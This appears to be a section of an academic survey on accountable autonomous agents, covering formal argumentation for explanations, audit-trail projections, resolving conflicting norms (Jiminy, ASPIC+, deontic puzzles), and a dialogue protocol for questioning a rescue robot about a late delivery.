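- A sufficient set is *minimal* if no smaller set is sufficient. "Smaller" can mean either a proper subset or a set with fewer members.

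In the earlier example, the report that C3 had left the direct route defended the argument for S1 taking that route. This report is both sufficient and necessary for accepting the argument.

Borg and Bex also apply these ideas to the premises of arguments, which are closer to the facts in a trace. In one of their examples, there are three premises, r, s and t, and two rules. One rule derives u from r and s, and the other derives u from s and t. No argument attacks another. The explanation of u comes out as follows:

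1. The sufficient sets of premises are {r, s} and {s, t}.
2. Their intersection is {s}, so s is necessary.
3. Neither argument is necessary as a whole, because the other would establish u without it.

Under the 2019 condition, a reply that cites only r and t would be valid, because s alone does not yield u. That reply omits s, the one premise that both arguments need.

A stricter condition could require that the cited facts entail the answer by themselves and that no proper subset of them does. Borg and Bex do not propose this as a test of accountability, but it follows naturally from their definitions. Applied to the mapping question with facts a, b and c, the two tests give these results:

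| Facts cited | 2019 condition | Stricter condition |
|---|---|---|
| a | Fails | Fails |
| c | Fails | Passes |
| a and b | Fails | Passes |
| a and c | Passes | Fails |
| a, b and c | Passes | Fails |

*Change in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation* (2025), which studies arguments with numerical strengths, sets a condition similar to the 2019 one. It requires a necessary explanation to contain at least one argument from every minimal sufficient explanation. This condition helps show what would have to change for the result to change, but meeting it does not make the cited facts a justification.

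The stricter condition still lets S1 cite a and b without mentioning the operator's authorisation. If the operator then raises the required priority to 8 to stop such flights, the authorisation will still permit S1 to request one. An operator who wants to change S1's behaviour needs every minimal support, and there can be very many. If an answer depends on ten conditions and the trace contains two independent proofs of each, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 minimal supports. Asking only for the support with the fewest facts would not help, because S1 would then always cite c.

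The same problem arises with "why not" questions, for which Borg and Bex have separate definitions. An argument is necessary for the rejection of A if removing that argument makes A acceptable. In the earthquake scenario, the age of the map was the only obstacle to a mapping flight, so lowering the threshold to one hour would have allowed S1 to request the flight. If there had also been no drone available, each obstacle would have been sufficient to rule out the flight and neither would have been necessary, so lowering the threshold would have made no difference. Borg and Bex prove that if no argument is necessary for a rejection, the rejected argument has at least two direct attackers. An operator who receives an empty list of necessary reasons should therefore look for more than one obstacle.

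Lawyers know this as a weakness of the "but-for" test, which asks whether an outcome would have occurred without a given event. *Beyond But-for Test* (2026) uses theories of actual causation to define counterfactual explanations for argumentation. When restricted to accepted arguments, these explanations are more selective than Borg and Bex's sufficient explanations.

Borg and Bex support their definitions with proofs and work through an example based on an argumentation system that the Dutch police use. Their algorithm runs in polynomial time once the extensions are known. It can compute the necessary arguments for an accepted argument, but not all the sufficient sets. To use any of this, S1 would also have to turn its trace into arguments, or at least into premises and rules.

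### Keeping less than the full trace

Full traces can become very large. If S1 records its position ten times a second, 48 hours of operation produce 1,728,000 position entries, almost none of which help to explain a choice of plan. Cranefield and colleagues therefore look for a projection, a function f that turns each full trace τ into a smaller record f(τ). For a given scope S, the projection must satisfy the following condition for every question q in scope, every possible trace τ and every answer σ:

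τ|q,S ⊨ σ(q)  ⇔  f(τ)|q ⊨ σ(q)

The vertical bar restricts a trace or record to what is relevant. The left side holds when the full trace, restricted to q and S, entails the answer, and the right side holds when the smaller record, restricted the same way, entails it. Because each side implies the other, the projection may not remove answers or add new ones.

Suppose the scope contains only questions about why S1 selected or rejected a plan. One projection keeps the options S1 considered at each decision, the option it selected, and every condition it tested, with the result and the values used. It drops positions and camera images. This projection satisfies the condition if the answers depend only on the entries it keeps. S1 can still report that it rejected the mapping flight because its map was two hours old.

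Another projection keeps only the selected plan and the conditions that made it applicable. The operator can still find out why S1 took the detour, but not why it did not request a mapping flight. The full trace entails the answer "the map was less than a day old", while the smaller record entails no answer, so the equivalence fails. S1 cannot reconstruct the answer later, because a different trace could leave the same record. On another morning, its map might be old enough but its mission priority only 4, and it might take the same detour because it lacked permission. The record would be the same on both mornings, but the correct answers would differ. A projection can work only if it never produces the same record from two traces that require different answers to a question in scope.

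A projection that satisfies the equivalence may still be inadequate, because the equivalence preserves answers but not the reasons for them. Suppose the operator may ask only whether S1 was permitted to request a flight. S1 could then store only "yes" or "no" for each decision and discard the priority and the age of the map. It would always answer correctly, but would no longer have the facts it needs to give valid reasons for a "yes". A designer should therefore also require the record to preserve an acceptable set of reasons for every answer.

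The choice of projection also depends on the scope staying the same. Cranefield and colleagues suggest allowing the question "could you have performed X?", which would help an account-taker who lacks the full trace. If X is a plan S1 never considered, a record of considered options is not enough to answer it. S1 would need its plan library as it was at the time, and an earlier inquiry may have led to changes since.

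Cranefield and colleagues leave open how to find a suitable projection for a given scope. They also raise the inverse problem of working out which questions one can answer from an existing audit trail. The inverse problem is probably more urgent for agents already in use, since their designers have usually decided what to log before anyone agrees on a scope.

### Relevance and privacy

Both the valid-reply conditions and the projection rely on a notion of relevance, and Cranefield and colleagues do not know whether it can be defined. If it cannot, they let the restricted trace equal the full trace. Borg and Bex's definition of relevance partly solves this problem, because a program can check whether a chain of attacks connects one argument to another. But their definition covers only arguments already in the framework.

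In a later episode of the earthquake story, temperatures fall sharply and a mapping drone crashes because its battery drains too quickly. An inquiry finds that the drone's battery check before the mission ignored temperature, probably because the drone came from a country with a warm climate. Temperature was irrelevant by the drone's own standard, so it had no reason to record it. The supervisor considered temperature relevant only after the crash. Cranefield and Oren doubt that there is a provably correct choice of what to record and suggest that organisations may have to set norms for it. Such a norm could require drones to log the temperature even if their own planning never uses it.

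Recording more makes privacy harder to protect. If relevance cannot be defined and T is the full trace, S1 could validly answer a question about Wednesday's delivery by sending the operator everything, including data from Tuesday's job for the field hospital.

Even a precise definition of relevance would not always keep the two jobs apart. Suppose S1 started Wednesday's delivery with a low battery because it had driven a long way for the hospital and had not recharged afterwards. Both facts are needed to explain the low battery. The 2019 condition would let S1 cite only its failure to recharge and keep the hospital trip private, whereas the stricter condition would require it to mention the trip as well. Accepting partial reasons can thus protect third parties, but it also lets S1 conceal facts for worse motives. As a compromise, S1 could report that "another job used 60 per cent of the battery",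 which supports the answer without revealing whose job it was.

### What the account-taker cannot check

The operator receives only the reply, but would need all of T to verify that "no answer" is valid. Checking the reasons under the 2019 condition also requires all of T, because the test depends on what the facts S1 left out would still entail. Under the stricter condition, an operator who knows S1's rules can tell from the reply alone whether the cited facts entail the answer and whether any of them is superfluous. The operator still cannot tell whether the facts are genuine or whether S1 had a further reason that it did not mention.

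C3's log would show where C3 was at 09:00, and the mapping drones' data would show whether they had missed the obstacle. But no other robot recorded which options S1 rejected. If S1 immediately sent each log entry to an independent server, the operator could detect later changes and deletions, but not entries that S1 never wrote.

An operator who sees only part of the trace may also not know what to ask. In the story, the operator already knows that S1 could have requested a mapping flight. An operator who did not know this would have to ask which options S1 had considered, and under the 2019 definition S1 could name only the direct route. A designer can prevent this by requiring S1 to list every σ that the trace entails, though the operator would still have to trust that the list was complete.

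## Resolving conflicts between obligations with arguments

An accountable agent can have a duty to answer one party's question and a duty to another party to keep the answer confidential. For instance, a full answer about S1's low battery would have revealed its trip for the field hospital. S1 could avoid that conflict by describing the trip vaguely, but such a compromise is not always possible. When it isn't, the agent has to work out which obligation holds and be able to give its reasons later. In structured argumentation, each obligation is the conclusion of an argument, so anyone who disputes the obligation has to attack a particular part of that argument.

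### From norms to arguments

*The Jiminy Advisor* (Liao, Pardo and colleagues, 2023) builds arguments from facts and three kinds of norm. A regulative norm attaches an obligation to a condition. A constitutive norm makes one thing count as another, such as a signature under stated terms counting as a contract. A permissive norm describes an exception, such as allowing a professional to break a client's confidentiality if the client is a threat to others.

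The construction starts from brute facts, which are observations that all parties share. Constitutive norms turn brute facts into institutional facts, which may trigger further constitutive norms. Regulative and permissive norms then turn facts of both kinds into obligations and permissions. As an illustration, suppose C3 sent S1 a casualty's pulse readings so that S1 would load the right supplies, and S1 kept them in its trace. A constitutive norm and then a regulative norm lead from this fact to an obligation:

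pulse readings in trace ⇒ medical data in trace ⇒ withhold the readings

An opponent can attack such an argument in three ways. *Building Jiminy Cricket* (Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre, 2019) illustrates them with a smart home that detects a teenager smoking marijuana. The legal argument is that a minor who smokes marijuana is behaving illegally, and that the house should alert the police to illegal behaviour.

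- Rebutting attacks a conclusion. The parents argue that the house should not alert the police once it has alerted them.
- Undercutting attacks the application of a norm. The child argues that if the smoking has a medical purpose, one cannot infer from it that the behaviour is illegal.
- Undermining attacks a premise. The house has observed that the smoking was recreational, which contradicts the child's assumption of a medical purpose.

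An attack succeeds, and is called a defeat, only if the attacking argument is not weaker than its target. In *The Jiminy Advisor*, facts prevail over obligations, because letting duties override facts would be wishful thinking. Permissions also prevail over obligations, because they represent exceptions. These rules do not rank obligations against each other, so any priority between two obligations has to come from another source.

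### A request for the whole trace

The following constructed example uses all three attacks. The operator asks S1 for the whole trace of the late delivery, which includes the pulse readings. S1 has two arguments:

- A1: S1 must disclose its whole trace to the operator, because the operator has asked for it and the request is within the agreed scope.
- A2: S1 must withhold the readings, because they count as medical data and a norm requires S1 to keep medical data confidential.

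S1 cannot fulfil both obligations, so A1 and A2 rebut each other. This analysis omits the undisputed facts, which would belong to every extension. A1 and A2 each have an attacker, so Def(∅) = ∅ and the grounded extension is empty. The preferred extensions are {A1} and {A2}.

If confidentiality has priority over disclosure, A2 defeats A1, but A1 no longer defeats A2. Def(∅) = {A2} and Def({A2}) = {A2}, so {A2} is the grounded extension. It is also the only preferred extension, so S1 must withhold the readings.

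Without that priority, a further argument can settle the matter:

- A3: The confidentiality norm does not apply to this request, because the operator holds an authorisation to see casualties' medical data.

A3 undercuts A2, and neither A1 nor A2 attacks A3. The computation is:

1. Def(∅) = {A3}, because only A3 has no attacker.
2. Def({A3}) = {A1, A3}, because A2 is the only attacker of A1, and A3 attacks A2.
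3. Def({A1, A3}) = {A1, A3}, so the procedure stops.

S1 must now disclose the whole trace. But then it checks the date on the authorisation:

- A4: The authorisation expired at noon, and it is now 14:00.

A4 undermines A3 by denying that the operator still holds a valid authorisation. Def(∅) = {A4}, and Def({A4}) is also {A4}. A4 protects A2 from A3 but not from A1, and nothing protects A1 from A2. The original conflict is open again:

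| Arguments | Priority | Grounded extension | Preferred extensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1, A2 | None | ∅ | {A1} and {A2} |
| A1, A2 | Confidentiality | {A2} | {A2} |
| A1, A2, A3 | None | {A1, A3} | {A1, A3} |
| A1, A2, A3, A4 | None | {A4} | {A1, A4} and {A2, A4} |

If S1 had disclosed the readings at 11:50, it could later justify the disclosure with A3, even though A3 fails at 14:00. S1's trace should therefore show which arguments it had when it decided.

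The wording of A1 also affects what S1 must disclose. When confidentiality wins, S1 rejects the duty to disclose the whole trace, and nothing in the example then obliges it to disclose even its route log. *A structured argumentation framework for detaching conditional obligations* (Beirlaen and Straßer, 2016) presents a formal system in which the result depends on how the norms are written. If a single norm requires S1 to disclose the log and the readings together, the dispute over the readings blocks both duties. If each has its own norm, S1 must still disclose the log.

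*Stable Normative Explanations* (2023) relates argumentation to deontic logic by treating, roughly, what the system can prove as obligatory and the opposite of what it cannot prove as permitted. When the deadlock between A1 and A2 leaves the grounded extension empty, S1 would then be permitted to hand over the readings merely because two norms conflict. An explicit authorisation is a stronger kind of permission because somebody has granted it. *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic* (2012) gives such permissions their own rules, which only obligation rules can attack. For medical data, a designer should probably require an explicit permission before S1 discloses anything.

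### ASPIC+ or assumption-based argumentation

Pardo, van der Torre and Yu, in *Advanced Intelligent Systems and Reasoning*, name three main ways of building arguments from a knowledge base: classical logic, ASPIC systems and assumption-based argumentation. The disclosure example follows ASPIC+, where a norm is a defeasible rule (one that can have exceptions) and all three kinds of attack are available.

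In assumption-based argumentation, an argument can be attacked only at its assumptions. A2 would include the explicit assumption "the confidentiality norm applies here", and A3 would attack that assumption. To reproduce the rebuttal between A1 and A2, the designer would have to state that a duty to disclose contradicts this assumption, and that a duty to withhold contradicts the corresponding assumption of A1. The resulting extensions are the same. The designer must specify more in advance, but the program has to handle only one kind of attack.

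The choice matters more once there are priorities. If a weaker argument attacks a stronger one, the simplest solution is to ignore the attack. But if the stronger argument doesn't attack back, the agent might then accept both even though they conflict. ABA+, a version of assumption-based argumentation with preferences, instead reverses the attack so that the stronger argument defeats the weaker one. *The Jiminy Advisor* does the same for its ASPIC-style arguments.

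Designers also have to choose how to represent exceptions. *The Jiminy Advisor* has no undercutting, so A3 would become a permission not to withhold the readings. This gives the same results as before, but the results would differ if the field hospital had its own confidentiality norm. An undercutting A3 would disable only the norm it names, so the hospital's norm would still oblige S1 to withhold the readings, whereas a permission would defeat both obligations. Undercutting seems safer here because an operator's authorisation should not cancel the hospital's rule.

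### Duties that arise from violation

Some duties arise only because the agent has already broken another one. Suppose S1 must report every deadline it misses. The following four statements are an illustration modelled on a puzzle that Roderick Chisholm published in 1963:

1. S1 must reply by the deadline.
2. If S1 replies by the deadline, it must not report a missed deadline.
3. If S1 does not reply by the deadline, it must report a missed deadline.
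4. S1 did not reply by the deadline.

These statements are perfectly compatible, and none of them follows from the others. Standard deontic logic has difficulty preserving both properties. Write r for "S1 replies by the deadline" and m for "S1 reports a missed deadline". A natural translation is

O(r),  O(r → ¬m),  ¬r → O(m),  ¬r

One axiom of the logic allows the step from O(p → q) and O(p) to O(q), so the first two formulas yield O(¬m). The last two yield O(m). Another axiom rules out conflicting obligations, so the formulas are inconsistent, even though they describe an ordinary failure.

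Changing the translation does not help much. If the second formula becomes r → O(¬m), it follows from ¬r alone, because a conditional with a false antecedent is true. If the third becomes O(¬r → m), it follows from O(r) alone, but so does O(¬r → e) for any e, including "S1 erases its log".

Logicians have proposed many remedies. *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (2025) lists several from the past fifty years, such as making "ought" sensitive to context, letting obligations change over time, and using a special operator for conditional obligation. Its own solution treats norms as constraints that other information can pre-empt. *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) instead requires every derived obligation to be consistent with the facts.

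Beirlaen and Straßer's solution is argumentative. They write □A to mean that A is settled, so that nobody can change it any more. One of their examples is a book that a reader did not return by its due date. Applied to S1, their method gives these arguments:

- B1: It is settled that S1 did not reply by the deadline.
- B2: S1 must reply by the deadline.
- B3: S1 must not report a missed deadline. This argument combines B2 with statement 2.
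- B4: S1 must report a missed deadline. This argument combines statements 3 and 4.

A settled fact attacks any obligation that it makes impossible to fulfil and every argument built on that obligation. B1 therefore attacks B2 and B3. B3 and B4 attack each other, but B1 defends B4. The grounded extension therefore contains B1 and B4, so S1 must report the missed deadline.

The result depends on □. If S1's program recorded the missing reply as an ordinary fact rather than a settled one, B1 would not be available. B3 and B4 would then block each other, and S1 would have no accepted duty to report. The program must therefore mark the reply as settled when the deadline passes.

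The solution also complicates accountability. B2 is no longer accepted, so S1 would find no violation if it checked only its accepted obligations. Liao and colleagues suggest that a violated obligation keeps its force but can no longer prompt immediate action. S1 should at least keep B2 in its trace, along with the reason for rejecting it, because a rejection indicates a violation if it rests on a settled fact but not if it rests on a valid exception.

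*A logic for default deontic reasoning* illustrates this difference with two examples. In the first, one ought not to kill, but anyone who does kill ought to do it gently. In the second, one ought not to kill Fido the dog, but ought to kill him if he is attacking a child. The gentle murderer has still done wrong, while someone who kills Fido to protect the child has not. Similarly, if a norm suspended deadlines during rescue operations, S1's late reply would not be a violation and there would be nothing to report.

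Few formalisms are equally good at handling duties that arise after a violation and exceptions to duties. According to *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics (Extended Version)* (2026), logics based on preferences among possible worlds are good at the first, while systems based on explicit norms are good at the second. The paper extends a logic of preferences so that new information can cancel an earlier conclusion.

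*The Jiminy Advisor* avoids Chisholm's puzzle by not letting one obligation trigger another norm, so B3 never arises. However, this restriction also blocks duties one would expect to follow. For example, if a norm requires S1 to consult its log whenever it replies, a duty to reply does not create a duty to consult the log. The second duty arises only when the reply is already a fact.

### What the proofs establish about consistency

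Beirlaen and Straßer prove that the obligations their basic system accepts are always jointly consistent, and that the system accepts whatever follows logically from them. A conflict between norms does not affect unrelated obligations. If one norm requires p, another requires ¬p and a third requires q, the system accepts only the obligation to do q. In standard deontic logic, the first two requirements would be a contradiction, from which anything follows.

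Liao and colleagues prove that within any one grounded, preferred, complete or stable extension, no two accepted facts or obligations contradict each other, and no accepted permission contradicts an accepted obligation. Two preferred extensions may still contradict each other, which is how the system represents a moral dilemma. The proof covers only pairs that the designer has declared incompatible.

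Checking obligations only in pairs may miss some conflicts. For example, the operator might ask S1 three questions at once, each taking six minutes to answer, with all answers due in 15 minutes. S1 can answer any two in time but not all three. No pair of obligations is incompatible, so the Jiminy system would accept all three. In Beirlaen and Straßer's system, the designer can add the constraint that S1 cannot give all three answers. Any two of the obligations then yield an argument against the third, and the grounded extension contains none of them. This is consistent, but hardly what the operator wants, since S1 could have answered two of the questions. To answer two, S1 would need a priority among the questions or a less cautious criterion than the grounded extension.

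Beirlaen and Straßer also report that their system lacks a property called cautious monotonicity. Adding a correctly derived obligation to S1's norms can therefore make S1 give up another obligation it had accepted. Designers should recompute all the obligations after any change to the norms.

These are mathematical results about small formal systems. A rival approach, input/output logic, has been implemented in a reasoner called rio. This logic represents each norm as a pair of formulas, one for its condition and one for its requirement. *A Reduction of Input/Output Logics to SAT* (2025) describes how rio translates questions about such norms into satisfiability problems, for which efficient solvers exist.

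### Jiminy: norms from several parties

The norms of an agent such as S1 may come from several organisations and legal systems. In the Jiminy architecture, the manufacturer, the users and the lawmakers each supply a set of norms in advance, and an argumentation engine inside the agent searches for a recommendation that resolves their disagreements.

In the 2019 version, the smart home's arguments have two preferred extensions. In one, the legal argument prevails and the house should alert the police. In the other, the parents' and manufacturer's arguments prevail and it should not. To choose between them, Liao and colleagues attach values to the arguments and rank legality highest, followed by responsibility, privacy, autonomy, benefit to consumers and health. They then need a principle for comparing the extensions' sets of values. Under their democratic principle, one set is at least as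 good as another if, for each value in the other set, it contains a value ranked at least as high. The house then alerts the police, because the other set contains no value ranked as high as legality. Their elitist principle in effect compares the lowest-ranked value in each set, which is health in both, so the sets tie.

The 2023 version replaces this ranking of values with a procedure in four levels. The example is a smart speaker that collects data on its users and discovers a threat to society. Jiminy moves up a level only if the previous one leaves a dilemma:

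| Level | What Jiminy considers | Resulting obligations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Each party's arguments separately | Lawmakers: comply with the law. Users: protect privacy. Manufacturer: collect data without permission |
| 2 | All the arguments together | Collect data without permission and report the threat; or protect privacy |
| 3 | New arguments that combine the parties' norms | Comply with the law and the GDPR and report the threat; or collect data without permission and report the threat; or comply with the GDPR and protect privacy |
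| 4 | Norms about which party takes precedence | Comply with the law and the GDPR and report the threat |

The obligation to comply with the GDPR, the European data protection regulation, appears only at level 3 because it depends on both parties' norms. The manufacturer's norms state that a company registered in Norway counts as doing business there, and the lawmakers' norms require such a business to comply with the GDPR. Combining these norms makes the dilemma worse in this case. But in a variant of the example where the lawmakers have a norm that permits the business not to protect privacy, level 3 resolves the dilemma without any ranking of the parties.

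Level 4 uses norms such as "if there is a threat, the lawmakers take precedence over the users". A party might try to gain precedence by describing the facts in a convenient way, so Liao and colleagues require Jiminy to accept the argument for a precedence before applying it. They warn that the number of candidate extensions can grow exponentially from level to level. If time is short, Jiminy can start at level 1 and improve its recommendation until the deadline.

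### Do the priorities make the moral decision?

One may object that these methods only carry out a decision that somebody has already made. S1 withheld the pulse readings because its designer ranked confidentiality above disclosure. The smart speaker reported the threat because a norm ranked lawmakers above users. Liao and colleagues take such norms as given and say that the source of the norms depends on the domain.

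The objection is correct that people supply the moral content, but they supply some of it outside the priorities. In the smart speaker example, the designer has also declared that complying with the law is incompatible with protecting privacy, which is debatable because the GDPR is a law that protects privacy. Without this declaration, and with the same priorities, only the manufacturer's argument for collecting data without permission still defeats the users' argument for privacy. The lawmakers take precedence over the manufacturer, and their argument for complying with the law defeats the manufacturer's argument. The argument for privacy therefore stands and defeats the users' argument for reporting, so the speaker protects privacy and does not report the threat.

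Even a complete ranking of the norms can leave the result open. Liao, Oren and colleagues (2017), in *Prioritized Norms in Formal Argumentation*, discuss a corporal who has orders from three officers. The Captain orders that the heating be on in winter. The Major, who outranks the Captain, orders that the window stay closed in winter. The Colonel, who outranks both, orders that the window be open whenever the heating is on. It is winter, and there are at least three ways to apply the ranking:

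- *Greedy* always applies the highest-ranking order whose condition is already met. At the start, only the Captain's and the Major's orders qualify, so the Major's comes first and then the Captain's. The heating is on and the window is closed.
- *Reduction* assumes a possible outcome, treats every order that applies in it as unconditional, and checks whether Greedy leads back to the same outcome. The result is that the heating is on and the window is open.
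- *Optimization* first selects the highest-ranking orders that the corporal can obey together. These are the Colonel's and the Major's, so he must keep the window closed and has no duty to turn on the heating.

Liao and colleagues prove that when no two norms have the same rank, Greedy corresponds to judging an argument by its weakest norm, and Reduction to judging it by its last norm. Representing Optimization requires additional defeats. The argument for opening the window consists of the Captain's order followed by the Colonel's, so it is the weaker argument under Greedy and the stronger one under Reduction. A designer who picks one of these principles from a software library may not realise that the choice decides whether the corporal opens the window.

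The objection should therefore be broader, because moral decisions also enter through the wording of the norms, the list of incompatible options, the principle for comparing arguments and the choice of extensions. Argumentation does not justify these decisions, but it lets people find out which of them a result depends on. After a disclosure, for example, the operator could establish that S1 relied on A3 and that checking the expiry date would have removed A3. The account-taker could then question the people who made the relevant decision as well as S1.

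The parties that supply Jiminy's norms still have little influence over how it uses them. Pardo and colleagues concede that it may combine a party's norms in ways the party cannot control. They propose a Dialogue Jiminy, in which software representatives of the parties would choose their own arguments and try to persuade each other. In April 2026, the project's publications page at the University of Luxembourg still listed only the 2023 article on the original system.

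## The dialogue in which an account is demanded, defended and judged

An agent can use argumentation to work out what it should do and why, but the account-taker may know different facts or reject some of the agent's premises. In an inquiry, the two must exchange arguments under rules both can follow.

An inquiry takes time and effort, so the account-taker first has to decide whether to hold one. Cranefield and Oren describe a taxi driver who estimates that a trip to the airport will take 20 to 30 minutes. A passenger who arrives after 25 minutes cannot reasonably complain that the trip could have taken 20. If the taxi arrives 31 minutes late, the passenger could demand an account, but this may be worth the effort only if the delay had consequences, such as a missed flight. In the earthquake scenario, the condition of the wounded worsened, so the operator has good reason to ask for an account.

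### Why a question creates an obligation

Traum and Allen, in *Discourse Obligations in Dialogue Processing*, argued in 1994 that utterances place obligations on the people who hear them. A question obliges the hearer to respond, whatever the hearer's own goals are. Most computational models of the time explained answers by the speakers' intentions. In these models, the hearer recognises that the speaker wants to know something, adopts this goal and answers to be cooperative. Traum and Allen objected that this does not explain why hearers respond when they do not know the answer or do not want to help. A stranger who asks for the time usually gets a response, although the two people share no plan. Their approach suits accountability, because an account-giver may have strong reasons to keep quiet.

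Their rules include the following:

- A promise obliges the speaker to do what was promised.
- A request obliges the hearer to accept or reject it, but not to ignore it.
- A question obliges the hearer to answer.
- An utterance that the hearer did not understand, or believes to be faulty, creates an obligation to repair it.

Traum and Allen built these rules into TRAINS, a system that helped a user plan rail shipments, such as getting a boxcar of oranges to Bath by 8 a.m. In each cycle the program first dealt with its obligations, then carried out its intentions, and only then considered its goals.

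An inquiry needs stricter rules than Traum and Allen's in some respects. They mention politicians at press conferences, who must respond but try not to reveal the answer, and they let speakers meet the obligation to respond by saying they cannot answer. In an inquiry, an evasive reply to a question within its scope should not meet that obligation, and "I don't know" has to agree with the agent's trace.

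The order of replies also matters when they have deadlines. TRAINS kept each speaker's open obligations on a stack and dealt with the newest first. Suppose the operator asks S1 one question at 14:00 and another at 14:10, each with a deadline of 15 minutes. S1 is busy until 14:10 and needs four minutes for each answer. If it takes the newer question first, it answers the older one at 14:18 and misses the deadline. If it takes the older question first, it meets both deadlines.

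TRAINS removed an obligation from the stack as soon as it formed the intention to respond, and put it back if it dropped the intention. An accountable agent should keep the obligation open until it has sent the reply. Otherwise its records could show nothing outstanding while the operator is still waiting.

### A protocol with seven moves

Cranefield and Oren say that agents need a protocol for this phase of accountability, but they do not specify one. The protocol below is an illustration that combines Traum and Allen's obligations with public commitment stores. It has no proof or implementation.

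| Move | Precondition | Effect on the commitment stores | Obligation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ask(q) | The speaker is the account-taker, and q is in the agreed language and scope | None | The account-giver must reply before the deadline |
| reply(p) | The speaker owes a reply to an *ask* or a *why* | p enters the speaker's store | None; the duty to reply ends |
| why(p) | p is in the other party's store, and that party has not yet given reasons for it | None | The other party must reply with reasons or retract p |
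| challenge(p, r) | p is in the other party's store, and r is an argument against it | r enters the speaker's store | The other party must challenge r in turn or concede it |
| concede(p) | p is in the other party's store | p enters the speaker's store | The speaker must retract any earlier statement that conflicts with p |
| retract(p) | p is in the speaker's store | p leaves the speaker's store | If p answered an *ask*, the speaker must reply again |
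| close | The speaker is the account-taker, and no obligation is open except overdue ones | The stores can no longer change | The account-taker must give a judgment |

Only the account-taker may use *ask* and *close*, but both parties may use the other moves. A question about conduct, such as "why did you not request a mapping flight?", is an *ask*. A party uses *why* to demand reasons for a statement the other party has already made. A reply to an *ask* must also pass the validity test against the trace.

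If S1 meets a deadline with a convenient answer and then withdraws it, the operator can still ask why S1 gave that answer, because the rule for *retract* removes a statement from the store but not from the transcript. The exception for overdue obligations in *close* prevents S1 from blocking the judgment by staying silent. The transcript would show the missing reply as a violation, which the operator can take into account.

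A speaker should be able to retract assertions but not promises. McBurney and Parsons point out in *Argument Schemes and Dialogue Protocols* that the right to revoke a commitment to act may belong to someone other than the speaker who made it. S1 could retract its statement that C3 was on the direct route if it discovered a mistake. But S1 had also agreed to give way to C3, and only C3 or the operator should be able to release it from that agreement.

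### Who has to prove what

Under this protocol, speakers have to defend the statements in their own stores. When the operator asks a question, S1 must answer, but its reply stands without proof until the operator disputes it. A *why* places the burden of proof on S1 alone, while a *challenge* also places a burden on the operator, because S1 may ask for the reasons behind the counterargument.

It therefore matters which of the two moves an account-taker must use to express a doubt. McBurney and Parsons discuss the philosopher Douglas Walton's "critical questions" for testing arguments from expert opinion. These cover whether the source is knowledgeable, is an expert in the right field, really made the claim, is trustworthy, agrees with other experts and has evidence. McBurney and Parsons add whether the source stands to gain if others accept the claim. In their view, the conclusion should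 not be accepted unless every question has a favorable answer, which places the burden on whoever relies on the expert.

Their example does not follow this rule consistently. When they test an expert's advice to wear masks against covid-19, they cite evidence of his knowledge. But they put the burden of proof on the doubter when they accept that he is trustworthy because they know of no lie he has told, and that he is disinterested because nothing suggests otherwise.

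A protocol can make this difference explicit. If S1 relied on a drone's report that the detour was clear, the operator could use *why* to ask what evidence the drone had. To allege that the drone is unreliable, the operator would have to use *challenge* and be ready to give reasons.

The parties also need a default for cases where neither can establish whether S1 acted properly. *A General Framework for Sound Assumption-based Argumentation Dialogues* (Fan and Toni, 2014) offers a way to specify one. In assumption-based argumentation, an assumption stands unless someone successfully argues for its contrary. The paper's example comes from the film *Twelve Angry Men*, in which jurors discuss whether a boy committed murder. The argument for his innocence assumes that nobody has proven him guilty, so the burden of proof is on anyone who thinks he did it.

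The operator could start by assuming either that S1 complied with its norms or that it did not. When the aim is to find out what happened, it makes sense to have S1 justify its conduct, because S1 holds most of the evidence. The operator should arguably have to show a violation before imposing a sanction, but that requirement would reward S1 for keeping poor records unless missing records count against it.

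### Questioning S1 and C3

In Cranefield and Oren's scenario, the operator asks questions and accepts the answers. Turns 1 to 10 below follow that scenario. Turn 11 shortens S1's next reply, which in the original explains both conditions of its rule for mapping flights. Turns 12 to 17 are a dispute added to show the other moves.

| Turn | Speaker and move | Change to the stores | Open obligations afterwards |
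|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator asks S1 for an account of the late delivery | None | S1: reply |
| 2 | S1 replies with its path plan | S1 adds the plan | None |
| 3 | Operator asks S1 why it did not take a more direct route | None | S1: reply |
| 4 | S1 replies that C3 was in the way | S1 adds this | None |
| 5 | Operator asks C3 why it was there | None | C3: reply |
| 6 | C3 replies that it was carrying out a high-priority rescue | C3 adds this | None |
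| 7 | Operator concedes C3's statement | Operator adds it | None |
| 8 | Operator asks S1 what delayed it | None | S1: reply |
| 9 | S1 replies that it met an unmapped obstacle | S1 adds this | None |
| 10 | Operator asks S1 why it did not request a mapping flight | None | S1: reply |
| 11 | S1 replies that its rule did not permit one | S1 adds this | None |
| 12 | Operator challenges this: the rule permitted a flight, because the mission's priority was above 5 | Operator adds this argument | S1: answer the challenge |
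| 13 | S1 challenges that argument: the map must also be at least a day old, and it was two hours old | S1 adds this argument | Operator: answer the challenge |
| 14 | Operator asks "why?" about the age of the map | None | S1: give reasons or retract; Operator: answer the challenge |
| 15 | S1 replies that the map dates from 07:00 and that it decided at 09:00 | S1 adds this | Operator: answer the challenge |
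| 16 | Operator concedes S1's argument | Operator adds it | Operator: retract the claim that the rule permitted a flight |
| 17 | Operator retracts that claim | Operator removes it | None |
| 18 | Operator closes the inquiry | The stores are final | Operator: give a judgment |

The burden of proof moves several times in this exchange. S1 has to respond after turn 12, and the operator after turn 13. The *why* in turn 14 gives S1 a burden again, but the operator still has to deal with S1's argument. If the operator had closed the inquiry before turn 18, a statement that conflicts with what S1 had shown would have remained.

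In the judgment, the operator lowers the map-age threshold from one day to one hour, so S1's rule becomes:

¬(priority > 5 ∧ map age ≥ 1 hour) → F(request mapping)

With a priority of 7 and a map two hours old, S1 would now be allowed to request a flight.

However, a permission does not trigger anything. S1 would have two applicable plans, taking the detour and requesting a flight, and it might still choose the detour. If the operator wants to be sure that S1 requests a flight, the new norm has to be an obligation:

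priority > 5 ∧ map age ≥ 1 hour → O(request mapping)

This version would have triggered a request on the morning of the delivery. It could have prevented the delay only if a drone had been available and the obstacle had already been there when the drone flew over. If an aftershock had blocked the detour at 09:30, for example, a flight at 09:10 would have shown a clear route.

### Tactics and soundness

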